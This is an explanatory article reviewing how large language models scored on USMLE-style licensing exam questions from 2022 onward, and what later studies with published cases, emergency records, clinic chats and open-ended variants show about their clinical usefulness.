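# Language models' medical licensing exam scores and what they predicted about clinical use

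## What the exam studies measured and what was claimed for them

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and converses in ordinary language. In December 2022, two groups reported that LLMs had roughly reached the pass mark on questions from, or in the style of, the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). One group, working with a virtual lung clinic called AnsibleHealth, tested ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released weeks before. The other, at Google, tested Flan-PaLM and then adapted it for medicine as Med-PaLM. Many readers took the scores as a sign that LLMs were close to being useful in the clinic.

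Both groups tested the model alone, giving it each question directly and scoring its own answer. Later studies also tested assisted users, meaning clinicians or laypeople who consult a model and then give the answer or make the decision that is scored. These studies often measure things that an exam does not. Some score the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms) or the disposition (the choice of where to seek care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance). Some use process measures, which assess how care was given, such as the quality of notes or treatment plans. A few track patient outcomes, such as recovery, treatment failure, hospital admission or death.

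### The exam and its pass mark

The Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) run the USMLE, and state boards use the results when they license physicians. The exam has three parts, which USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026) describes. Step 1 is a one-day test of about 280 multiple-choice questions on the basic sciences behind medicine. Step 2 CK ("Clinical Knowledge") is a one-day test of about 316 questions on the knowledge needed to care for patients under supervision. Step 3 covers unsupervised practice and takes two days. It has about 412 multiple-choice questions and 13 or 14 computer simulations in which the examinee manages a case as it develops.

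Medical students typically take Step 1 after two years of study and Step 2 CK in their fourth year. Step 3 requires a medical degree and passes in the first two parts, and most people who take it have already worked for six months to a year as trainee doctors.

The USMLE passing standard is a minimum score on a three-digit scale, not a fixed percentage of correct answers. A committee of medical educators, practicing physicians, residents, people with state board experience and members of the public sets the minimum and reviews it every three or four years. According to USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025), the committee's latest review of Step 2 CK considered trends in performance, the precision of the scores, recommendations from panels of outside physicians and educators, and surveys of faculty, licensing officials and examinees. The committee then raised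 the minimum from 214 to 218. Statisticians also adjust scores to account for differences in difficulty between sets of questions.

The 60% pass mark used in all the AI studies is a rule of thumb. The USMLE bulletin says examinees typically need to answer about 60% of questions correctly to pass, but the exact share varies between Steps and between versions of the same Step. It is also a low bar for the people who take the exam. In 2025, 93% of first-time examinees from US MD-granting schools passed Step 1, according to USMLE's *Performance Data*.

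Many of the questions use a vignette, a short written patient case, prepared by an expert, that contains the patient facts needed to answer the question. Google Research's *Med-PaLM* page gives an example. A 32-year-old woman has had fatigue, breast tenderness and nausea for two weeks. Her last period was seven weeks ago, she takes carbamazepine for a seizure disorder, and her pregnancy test is positive. The examinee must choose whether the child is most at risk of renal dysplasia, meningocele, hearing loss or vaginal clear cell carcinoma. The answer is meningocele, a defect in the closure of the spine, because carbamazepine in early pregnancy raises the risk of such defects. The examinee has to recognize that the drug is the relevant fact and recall this risk.

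NBME keeps the live exam secret, so no outside researcher has given it to a model. Researchers have used two substitutes: the sample questions that the USMLE program publishes for examinees, and MedQA, a public set of USMLE-style multiple-choice questions. Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), all of whom worked at NBME, point out in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* that MedQA contains some official sample questions but that its compilers took the vast majority from test-preparation websites. Nobody has calibrated those questions against the real exam, so a score of 60% on MedQA may or may not correspond to a pass.

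### ChatGPT on the official sample questions

Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, used the official samples. They started from the 376 questions that the program released in June 2022, which was after the cutoff of ChatGPT's training data, so the model could not have memorized the answers. They removed questions with images, since ChatGPT could read only text, and put each remaining question to it in three formats:

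- Open-ended, with the answer choices deleted and a question such as "What would be the patient's diagnosis based on the information provided?"
- Multiple choice, word for word as an examinee would see it.
- Multiple choice with an added instruction to explain why each option was right or wrong.

Each entry went into a new chat. Two physicians graded every response independently, and a third settled the 21 items on which they could not agree. For accuracy, the graders marked each response as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate, which meant that they could not score it as right or wrong. Kung and colleagues reported every result twice, once without the indeterminate answers and once with them.

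| Format | Indeterminate answers | Step 1 | Step 2 CK | Step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended | excluded | 75.0% | 61.5% | 68.8% |
| Open-ended | included | 45.4% | 54.1% | 61.5% |
| Multiple choice, verbatim | excluded | 55.8% | 59.1% | 61.3% |
| Multiple choice, verbatim | included | 36.1% | 56.9% | 55.7% |
| Multiple choice, with reasons | excluded | 64.5% | 52.4% | 65.2% |
| Multiple choice, with reasons | included | 41.2% | 49.5% | 59.8% |

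With indeterminate answers excluded, six of the nine scores reach 60%. With them included, one does.

The gap comes from leaving out the answers that the graders could not score. In the verbatim format of Step 1, the percentages imply that ChatGPT got about 43 of 119 questions right. That is 36.1% of all the questions, but 55.8% of the roughly 77 answers that the graders could score. The best figure in the table, 75.0%, likewise reflects about 54 right out of 72 scorable answers, with some 47 left out.

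Yaneva and colleagues argue that the lower figure is the exam score, because the USMLE marks unanswered questions as wrong. That seems right. The higher figure, which leaves out the questions ChatGPT didn't answer, is useful to a student deciding how far to trust ChatGPT when it commits to an answer, but examinees can't exclude questions from their own scores. The verbatim format is also the only one of the three that matches the exam, and in that format ChatGPT scored below 60% on Steps 1 and 2 CK under either way of counting.

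The paper's question counts are also inconsistent. Kung and colleagues state that 350 questions remained after they removed those with images, but their counts for the three Steps (119, 102 and 122) add up to 343. Their December 2022 preprint had 305 questions, with only 93 for Step 1. Yaneva and colleagues also found 93 text-only questions among the 120 in the Step 1 sample, so it is hard to see how 119 could have remained.

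Kung and colleagues also emphasized ChatGPT's explanations. They reported that 88.9% of responses contained at least one insight that the graders found new, non-obvious and valid, and that the explanation agreed with the chosen answer in 94.6% of responses. They treated this agreement as a proxy for sound clinical reasoning. It is a weak proxy because, when ChatGPT had to justify its choices, the explanation also agreed with the answer in 85.1% of wrong responses.

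Better evidence on whether ChatGPT could pass came soon afterwards, and it was more favorable. Between February 20 and March 19, 2023, Yaneva and colleagues gave ChatGPT the full official sample three times, without the images, and marked anything other than the single correct option as wrong. It scored 61% to 64% on Step 1, 68% to 72% on Step 2 CK and 58% to 64% on Step 3. They judged this consistent with passing the first two, but did not conclude the same for Step 3, because its sample questions were easier than the real ones and the simulations were missing. They added that ChatGPT was well below a typical examinee, because first-time takers from accredited US schools average about two standard deviations above the passing standard. ChatGPT answered 20% of the questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

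ChatGPT's scores depended a good deal on whose questions the researchers used. In *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?* (Gilson, Safranek and colleagues, 2023), it scored 64.4% and 57.8% on the official Step 1 and Step 2 samples, but 44% and 42% on questions from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank that many medical students use. *In-depth analysis of ChatGPT's performance based on specific signaling words and phrases*, which used far more questions from the same bank, reported a score of 55.8% on 2,377 Step 1 questions. In these studies, ChatGPT in early 2023 scored close to the passing mark, above or below it depending on the questions and the scoring.

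### Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM

Google's group worked on a larger scale, using MedQA instead of official questions. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, by Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in *Nature* in July 2023. Flan-PaLM answered 67.6% of MedQA's four-option questions correctly, up from the previous best of 50.3% by PubMedGPT. On a harder version with five options, Flan-PaLM scored 62.0%.

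Google's group reached 67.6% on MedQA by having the model work through each question 11 times, with written reasoning, and taking the most common answer. This added more than seven points, so a single attempt without written reasoning would have scored around 60%. In a separate experiment, the group let the model withhold the answers on which its repeated attempts agreed least. When it skipped 45% of the questions, accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%, but the group kept 67.6% as its main result.

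Both of these scores belong to Flan-PaLM. Google Research's web page mistakenly credits the 67.6% to Med-PaLM, a later adaptation of Flan-PaLM that the group made because Flan-PaLM's written answers to ordinary health questions were poor. The group took 140 questions of the kind people type into a search engine and collected answers from Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a panel of clinicians. Other clinicians then rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them, and laypeople rated how helpful they were.

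| Rating of the answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In line with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Important information missing | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Helpful (lay raters) | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Med-PaLM and the clinicians each gave roughly eight potentially harmful answers out of 140. But about 26 of Med-PaLM's answers contained incorrect or inappropriate content, compared with two of the clinicians'. The researchers suggest that the adaptation taught the model to write longer answers, which omit less but have more room for mistakes.

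Only one person rated each answer on each question, so small differences in the table mean little. The harm ratings are also guesses about what might happen if somebody acted on the answer, and Singhal and colleagues call them subjective estimates.

I think the comparison between the two models is the most useful part of the study, though the group does not present it this way.

*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Med-PaLM scored 67.2% on MedQA. Flan-PaLM's score was practically the same, at 67.6%, but raters saw possible harm in 29.7% of its answers, compared with 5.9% of Med-PaLM's.

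### Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4

Within about three months, scores had risen well above the pass mark. Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023, and Singhal, Tu and colleagues reported in May that it had scored 86.5% on MedQA's 1,273 test questions. They had trained it partly on MedQA's separate practice set and relied even more heavily on repeated attempts at each question. Physicians who compared written answers to 1,066 consumer health questions preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria.

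OpenAI's GPT-4 did as well without medical training or elaborate prompting. For *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), Nori, King and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI bought official practice material from NBME. They kept the questions that refer to images, although the version they tested could not process images. On the sample exam that Kung and colleagues had used, GPT-4 scored 86.7% with five worked examples in the prompt and 84.3% with none. (These figures follow the paper's results table; its introduction gives the higher score as the one without examples.) GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 58.8% and 56.9% respectively. *Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?*, a later comparison on Step 3-style questions, found a similar jump, from 56.9% to 84.7%.

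By the end of 2026, the leading models are several generations past GPT-4 and now have little difficulty scoring 60% on questions like these.

### The claims made at the time

In order of date, the main public claims ran as follows:

- December 2022: in their preprint, Kung and colleagues put ChatGPT "comfortably within the passing range". They also listed ChatGPT as an author.
- January 19 and 26, 2023: MedPage Today ran the headline "AI passes U.S. Medical Licensing Exam", and Medscape reported that ChatGPT had passed "without cramming". Yaneva and colleagues cite both as examples of journalists going beyond the results.
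- February 9, 2023: in the journal version, Kung and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT "now approaches the passing range". They also forecast that LLMs "will soon impact clinical medicine at large".
- The same day: the journal's publisher put out a press release, which Medical Xpress (2023) carried as *ChatGPT can (almost) pass the US Medical Licensing Exam*. The lead author's hospital, in Massachusetts General Hospital's *Research Spotlight* (2023), wrote "at or near the passing threshold".
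- February 10, 2023: the exam's own organizers replied, in *USMLE Program Discusses ChatGPT* (2023), that there was "insufficient evidence" for claims that AI could pass.
- March 2, 2023: a digest for clinicians, epocrates' *ChatGPT passes U.S. medical licensing exam* (2023), gave the result as "60% accuracy on all 3 parts".

The epocrates version is correct only for the open-ended format with indeterminate answers excluded, where ChatGPT scored above 60% on all three Steps. It did not do so in the format that examinees see. The publisher's "(almost)" was more careful, but the release quoted only the range from 52.4% to 75.0% and did not mention the lower set of scores. The American Medical Association's write-up, Lubell's *ChatGPT passed the USMLE. What does it mean for med ed?*, dropped the qualification from its headline but quoted an AMA vice president, Kimberly Lomis, who cautioned that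 the exam is just one metric of baseline medical knowledge.

Kung and colleagues called their experiment the first to reach the benchmark, and Google Research describes Med-PaLM as the first AI system to exceed the pass mark on USMLE-style questions. Google's numbers support its claim better, because Flan-PaLM scored above 60% with every question counted. However, the claim covers only "USMLE-style" questions, and people who repeated it tended to leave out that qualifier. Google Research also calls Med-PaLM 2 the first to reach "human expert level" on such questions, but gives no human score on the same questions for comparison. It built the model into MedLM, a family of healthcare models that it offered to Google Cloud customers.

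The USMLE program objected mostly that the studies covered only part of the exam. They had left out pictures, heart sounds and the Step 3 simulations, and MedQA came from a third party with no connection to the exam. The program also wrote that it would not be surprised if AI models improved dramatically, and GPT-4's results came out the following month.

The researchers were more cautious than the headlines. Kung and colleagues noted that their sample was small, that human grading is prone to error, and that only trials with real students could show whether ChatGPT helps people learn. Most of their paper is about medical education. The forecast about clinical medicine comes in the closing paragraph, where they support it by saying that AnsibleHealth's clinicians had begun to try ChatGPT for appeal letters to insurers, plain-language radiology reports and brainstorming on difficult cases.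 They report no measurements of how well this worked.

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues wrote that Med-PaLM "remains inferior to clinicians", that many limitations had to be overcome before such models could be used clinically, and that multiple-choice questions are easier than practice because experts have already assembled the case. They also warned that using an LLM to diagnose or treat an illness could do much more harm than using one to look up facts about a disease. Nori and colleagues reported far higher scores but still expected the first real uses to be low-stakes, with an expert checking the output.

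## The view that exam results foretold clinical skill

People who took the exam scores as a good sign had a reasonable argument. Doctors need a lot of medical knowledge and have to apply it to the case at hand, and the licensing exam tests both. LLM scores on exam questions also rose from around 60% to the mid-80s within a few months. If exam questions draw on the same knowledge and reasoning as care does, models that do well on them should also do well on harder and more realistic work, and later models did.

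Different people have defended different parts of this argument. The USMLE program maintains that its exam tests competencies essential to patient care. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* collects comments on an April 2026 paper in *Science*. Aldo Faisal, who works on AI at Imperial College London, calls the trajectory "unambiguous" there, with each generation of models outperforming the last. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at Edinburgh, says these systems are "no longer just passing medical exams or solving artificial test cases". But both want trials in real clinical settings before doctors rely on the models.

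### Doctors' scores and their patients' survival

Research on human doctors gives the argument some support. *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes* (Norcini et al., 2023) matched doctors' USMLE scores to 196,881 hospitalizations in Pennsylvania from 2017 to 2019. The patients had heart attacks, heart failure, strokes, pneumonia or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When a doctor's average score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of the patient dying in hospital (deaths divided by survivals) were 5.51% lower.

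Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalyzed the same data with a method that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. Their sample had 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. They found 6% lower odds of death for each standard deviation increase in score (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). This effect is small, since about 2.7% of the patients died in hospital and 6% lower odds therefore means roughly 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in mortality, and differences between hospitals for about 12%.

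Studies of other exams found similar links. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors. According to Medical Xpress (2024), patients of the doctors with top scores on the specialist board exam were less likely to die within seven days of admission or to be readmitted. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked poor results on two postgraduate exams to later disciplinary action.

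The Pennsylvania result warrants caution. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a blog post on the Norcini paper, points out that the paper's authors were affiliated with NBME, that examinees' fees paid for the study, and that nobody else has the scores needed to repeat it. The post also notes that, in the same analysis, having a female doctor was associated with 18% lower odds of death, more than three times the difference associated with one standard deviation of exam score.

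Even if exam results do predict clinical skill among doctors, they may not do so for language models. These studies compared doctors with one another, and all of them had been through medical school and supervised training and could examine patients in person. A model can get the same score without that training or the ability to examine a patient.

The Sheriff of Sodium suggests how the rest could explain the result. Residency programs use USMLE scores to choose trainees, so high scorers may get better training and jobs, which may benefit their patients. If so, the score is mostly a marker of training that a model never had. If medical knowledge itself saves lives, a knowledgeable model might help too, but somebody would still have to examine the patient and act on its advice. The data can't separate these explanations, because nobody can assign exam scores to doctors at random. Better evidence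 comes from testing models directly on clinical tasks.

### Difficult published cases

The *Science* paper, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, reports the most extensive test of this kind discussed here. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 series, models that work through a problem step by step before answering. They ran five experiments on written cases, mostly with an early version called o1-preview, and a sixth on emergency department records with the full o1.

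The first experiment used 143 case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2021 and September 2024. The journal's case conferences are hard diagnostic puzzles, and researchers have used them to test diagnostic software since the 1950s. For each case, the model wrote a differential diagnosis without being given options to choose from, and two physicians scored it.

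The correct diagnosis was on o1-preview's list in 78.3% of cases and at the top in 52%. On 70 of the cases, the list included the exact or a very close diagnosis 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4 in an earlier study. The physicians judged o1-preview's choice of the next test to order correct in 87.5% of 136 cases.

The journal had published these cases, so the model might have seen some of them in training. Accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before the training cutoff and 73.5% on later ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The percentages imply only 34 later cases, too few to rule out a modest advantage from memorization.

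Results on the other written cases were more mixed:

- On five cases about what to do next for a patient, o1-preview earned a median of 89% of the available points. GPT-4 had earned 42% in an earlier study, and doctors without AI 34%.
- On six diagnostic cases that nobody has ever released publicly, o1-preview scored 97% and GPT-4 92%. Doctors without AI had scored 74%. None of o1-preview's leads here was statistically significant.
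- On 18 teaching cases, o1-preview was no better than GPT-4 or physicians, by a statistically significant margin, at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

The first of these results casts some doubt on the idea that an exam score is a good measure of clinical skill. GPT-4 had scored in the mid-80s on the sample licensing exam, but it earned less than half the points on the management cases. It still did somewhat better than the doctors, which was consistent with its high exam score, but that score gave little indication of how much room for improvement remained.

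### Emergency department records

For the sixth experiment, the researchers randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They took the text from the health record without cleaning it up. They used the information available at three points: triage on arrival, the first evaluation by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care.

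At each point, o1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing their source. When asked to guess it, one scorer answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%, so the blinding worked well. The table gives the percentage of patients for whom each list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one, and the number of patients that percentage implies.

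| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| First evaluation by a physician | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record held the least information. By admission it led the better physician by only two patients. The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at the third.

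This is much closer to clinical work than an exam question, because no expert had selected the relevant facts for the model. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told NPR that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). Rodman also doubted that the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital.

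The comparison was limited, though, because the two physicians were internists rather than emergency doctors, and neither they nor the model could see the patient. They worked from a file, after staff had already talked to the patient and written down what seemed important. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency decisions often concern triage, disposition and immediate treatment more than the exact diagnosis. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in comments to the Science Media Centre, objected that the paper doesn't analyze which patients the model got wrong. Its errors might be concentrated in groups such as elderly people or those who don't speak English.

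The researchers also toned down their claims. Their preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), concluded that LLMs had achieved "superhuman performance" in general medical diagnosis and management. The *Science* version drops "superhuman" and concludes that LLMs have "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning". It calls urgently for prospective trials, which would use the models in care and track patients' outcomes. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors* points out that the model's answers in this experiment did not affect anyone's treatment.

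### A chatbot in a primary care clinic

Some of the same researchers also worked on a study at the same hospital that tested a chatbot with patients, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). The chatbot, Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. It ran on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models, with no additional medical training. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, which appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in *The Lancet* in October.

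The patients were adults with an urgent appointment at the hospital's primary care practice. Up to five days beforehand, each patient had a text chat with AMIE while a physician watched live, ready to stop the chat if the patient was in distress or at risk of harm. The physician then spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The clinician who was due to see the patient received a transcript and a summary.

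Reports give the number of patients as either 100 or 98. Of the 114 people who started the process, 100 finished the chat. Two of them missed their appointments, one because the symptoms had gone away and one because she was outside Massachusetts on the day of a video visit. The researchers could compare diagnoses and treatment plans with a clinician's for the remaining 98.

The supervising physicians did not have to stop any of the 100 chats. In the preprint, they added or corrected something in three, including one in which AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The figures are higher in coverage of the *Lancet* version. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six such chats, and Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports one invented statement and five chats in which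 supervisors added clinical information. A doctor rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had mentioned a possible cancer and made the patient anxious.

Zero stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also low-risk. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people seeking help for mental health problems. No patient needed to go to the emergency department, so the study did not test whether AMIE would send someone there when necessary.

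To assess AMIE's diagnoses, three physicians reviewed each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit and decided on a final diagnosis. This diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases, among the first three in 75%, and somewhere on the list of up to seven in 90%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because for 52 of the 98 patients no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis. It rested on the judgment of a clinician who might have read AMIE's list before the visit.

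Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the primary care clinicians, again without knowing the source. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE was at a disadvantage because it had no access to health records and couldn't examine anyone, while the clinicians also had its transcript. But a doctor's plan has to be affordable and workable, which multiple-choice questions don't test much.

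The results were also less favorable than those from earlier simulations, in which actors played the patients and AMIE outperformed primary care doctors in diagnosis and management. The doctors in those simulations had to use text chat, whereas doctors in the clinic saw patients in person or by video, and AMIE's advantage disappeared. Real patients also rated AMIE lower than the actors had, especially for trust. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the limits of testing with simulated patients.

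The study was single-arm, meaning that every patient used the chatbot. This design can show whether patients will complete the chats, how often a supervisor has to step in, and what clinicians think of the transcripts. Clinicians who had read the transcript rated it helpful for preparing for the visit in 33 of their 44 survey responses. But without a comparison group of similar patients who went straight to their appointment, the study can't show whether the chatbot made diagnoses more accurate, visits shorter or patients healthier.

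The title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), is rather hopeful. The preprint supports this claim largely with interviews and surveys, including interviews with ten clinicians who said they built rapport more quickly. According to Hits Radio, the researchers wrote that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

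Together, the two studies are good evidence that LLMs could do more than pass exams. Models released in 2024 and 2025, working from text alone, listed likely diagnoses about as well as clinicians did, and sometimes better. It is less clear how well exam scores predicted this, because neither study compared models' exam scores with their clinical results, and the models were much newer than the ones that made headlines in 2022 and 2023. The studies also scored the models' own answers and did not test whether clinicians make better decisions with a model's help, whether patients can safely use one unsupervised, or whether patients end up healthier.

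## The view that an exam score says little about clinical work

An exam question gives the facts of the case and usually a list of answers that includes the right one, but a doctor starts with neither. The patient may leave out an important symptom and mention several irrelevant ones, and the doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and whether to act before the results arrive. On this view, a model can know enough medicine to pass the exam and still lack much of what clinical work requires. Google's researchers had conceded part of this when they introduced Med-PaLM.

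Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, apply the argument to chatbots that would decide without a clinician how urgently a patient needs care. Eight of the thirteen authors work at a company, Atman Labs, and most of the others are hospital doctors or medical academics. In their example, a 41-year-old woman tells a chatbot she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds and was the worst of her life, which would suggest a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The chatbot doesn't ask and assigns her to routine follow-up.

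Proponents of this view accept that the models can give accurate information about subarachnoid hemorrhages, but object that they don't answer more cautiously when given less information about the patient. In a test they cite, with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, models were 97.5% accurate when given the complete history. With only 20% of the history, the models indicated that they couldn't yet decide in just 13.8% of cases, up from 5.2%, and their range of possible diagnoses was no wider. Exams also count every wrong answer equally, whereas missing a hemorrhage is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

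Researchers have tested two parts of this argument: that being given answer choices inflates models' exam scores, and that models do worse when they have to find the facts themselves.

### Exam questions without the answer choices

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models the same 2,576 questions with and without the answer choices. The questions came from MedQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, and a question bank for the USMLE. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. On MedQA alone, it fell from 88.0% to 59.3%, as this selection of models shows:

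| Model | MedQA with choices | MedQA without choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7% | 70.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0% | 56.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 35.1% |
| Average of all twelve | 88.0% | 59.3% |

The multiple-choice score did not always predict which model would do better without the choices. MedGemma 27B, which Google adapted for medicine, beat OpenAI's small general-purpose GPT-OSS 20B by almost seven points with the choices but trailed it by about six without them.

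Memorization probably explains little of the multiple-choice performance. When the models were given only the answer choices, the best of them could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions. But the twelve models averaged 81.0% in the multiple-choice format on questions they couldn't reconstruct, compared with 88.4% on those they could.

The 31-point drop probably overstates how much the models depend on the choices, though. Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the free-text answers by comparing them with the official answer. The researchers hired a veterinarian to check a sample of 50 verdicts, who agreed with 49, so the grading seems to have followed the answer key well. But exam questions often ask which of several options is the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. Without the options, several answers may be reasonable, and the key contains only one. Nananukul and Kejriwal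 don't mention removing such questions.

The models also seem to have written out less reasoning without the answer choices. The paper's token counts (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) imply an average of about 2,200 per question with the choices and 700 without, including the question itself. The comparison is rough because the first figure includes 500 questions from another set.

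In Kung and colleagues' study, by contrast, ChatGPT did about as well on the reworded, open-ended questions as on the multiple-choice ones.

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models without answer options, using only questions that a filter had marked as answerable that way. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 63.1% on these, compared with 75.1% on the full multiple-choice exams, although the two figures cover different questions. The filter was imperfect, and medical experts who checked a sample rejected the question itself in 167 of 1,200 cases. The automated grader was more lenient than the experts, accepting 270 of 743 answers while they accepted 220. The study left out the leading commercial models.

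The answer choices therefore help, but these studies can't establish how much. Even without the choices, every question came with a case that somebody else had put together.

### Guideline questions and laboratory reports

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, varied how much of that work the model had to do itself. They tested ten models on all three levels of their Med Evidence Bench.

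| Level | Items | What the model receives | Share of points earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question about a guideline's recommendation | 97.5% to 99.7% |
| Standardized scenarios | 852 | A short case with a clear question and the facts needed to answer it | 29.2% to 65.8% |
| Real-world scenarios | 365 | A patient's full laboratory report, with little background and no stated problem | 18.2% to 44.7% |

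Each guideline question had one correct option. For the other two levels, physicians split the expected answer into criteria and weighted each by clinical importance. An automated grader then marked which criteria each response met. A response with a safety-critical error, such as altering a test result, scored zero for that item. On a sample of real-world items, the grader matched the majority of three physicians in 94.5% of 1,296 judgments.

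On the real-world scenarios, the models earned an average of 77.0% of the points for identifying the relevant findings, but only 16.5% for matching the findings to medical evidence and 16.0% for recommending what to do next. The low evidence score is less serious than it looks, because a model could reach the right conclusion and still lose points for not naming a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, even though the prompts didn't ask for one.

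The low score for recommendations is harder to dismiss, since deciding what to do next is a large part of a doctor's job. But no physicians took the test, so nobody knows how many of these points a good doctor would earn. Scores also rose by about six percentage points for every additional 1,000 characters in a model's response.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the fall from 97% to below 45% doesn't measure how much harder real cases are, because the format and the grading changed between levels. But the results do show that the guideline questions were useless for choosing between these models. The best model answered at most seven more of them correctly than the worst, while scores on the laboratory reports differed by a factor of more than two.

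### Hospital cases in which the model orders the tests

An earlier study, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024), made models collect some of the facts themselves. It used the records of 2,400 patients from MIMIC, a de-identified hospital database. All the patients had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain and had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). The model received the patient's account of the illness and could then request a physical examination, laboratory results and scans before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

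The rules for using the data barred the researchers from sending it to OpenAI or Google, so they tested models based on Meta's Llama 2. Some of these had matched or beaten ChatGPT on medical exam questions.

On a subset of 80 patients, with all the information provided at the start, the models' average accuracy was 16 to 25 points below that of four hospital doctors. The models' accuracy fell further when they had to request the information. Across the full set of patients, Llama 2 Chat dropped from 58.8% to 45.5%, and the best of the three models that could do this task dropped from 67.8% to 54.9%.

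Some of the failures were basic. Llama 2 Chat correctly labeled only 26.5% of low test results as low, even though the normal range was next to the number. WizardLM requested a physical examination in only 63.9% of cases. The models rarely recommended removing part of the colon when diverticulitis had perforated it.

Newer models have largely overcome the weaknesses this study found. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes MIRA, a system that Ferber and colleagues (2026) built and tested on more than 500 emergency cases from the same database. MIRA chats with a simulated patient, orders and interprets tests, prescribes drugs and arranges admissions, choosing from more than 85,000 options. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, says MIRA used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. It reports that on the 311 cases that physicians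 also worked through, MIRA's diagnostic accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for the physicians. MIRA also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with their 38.3%.

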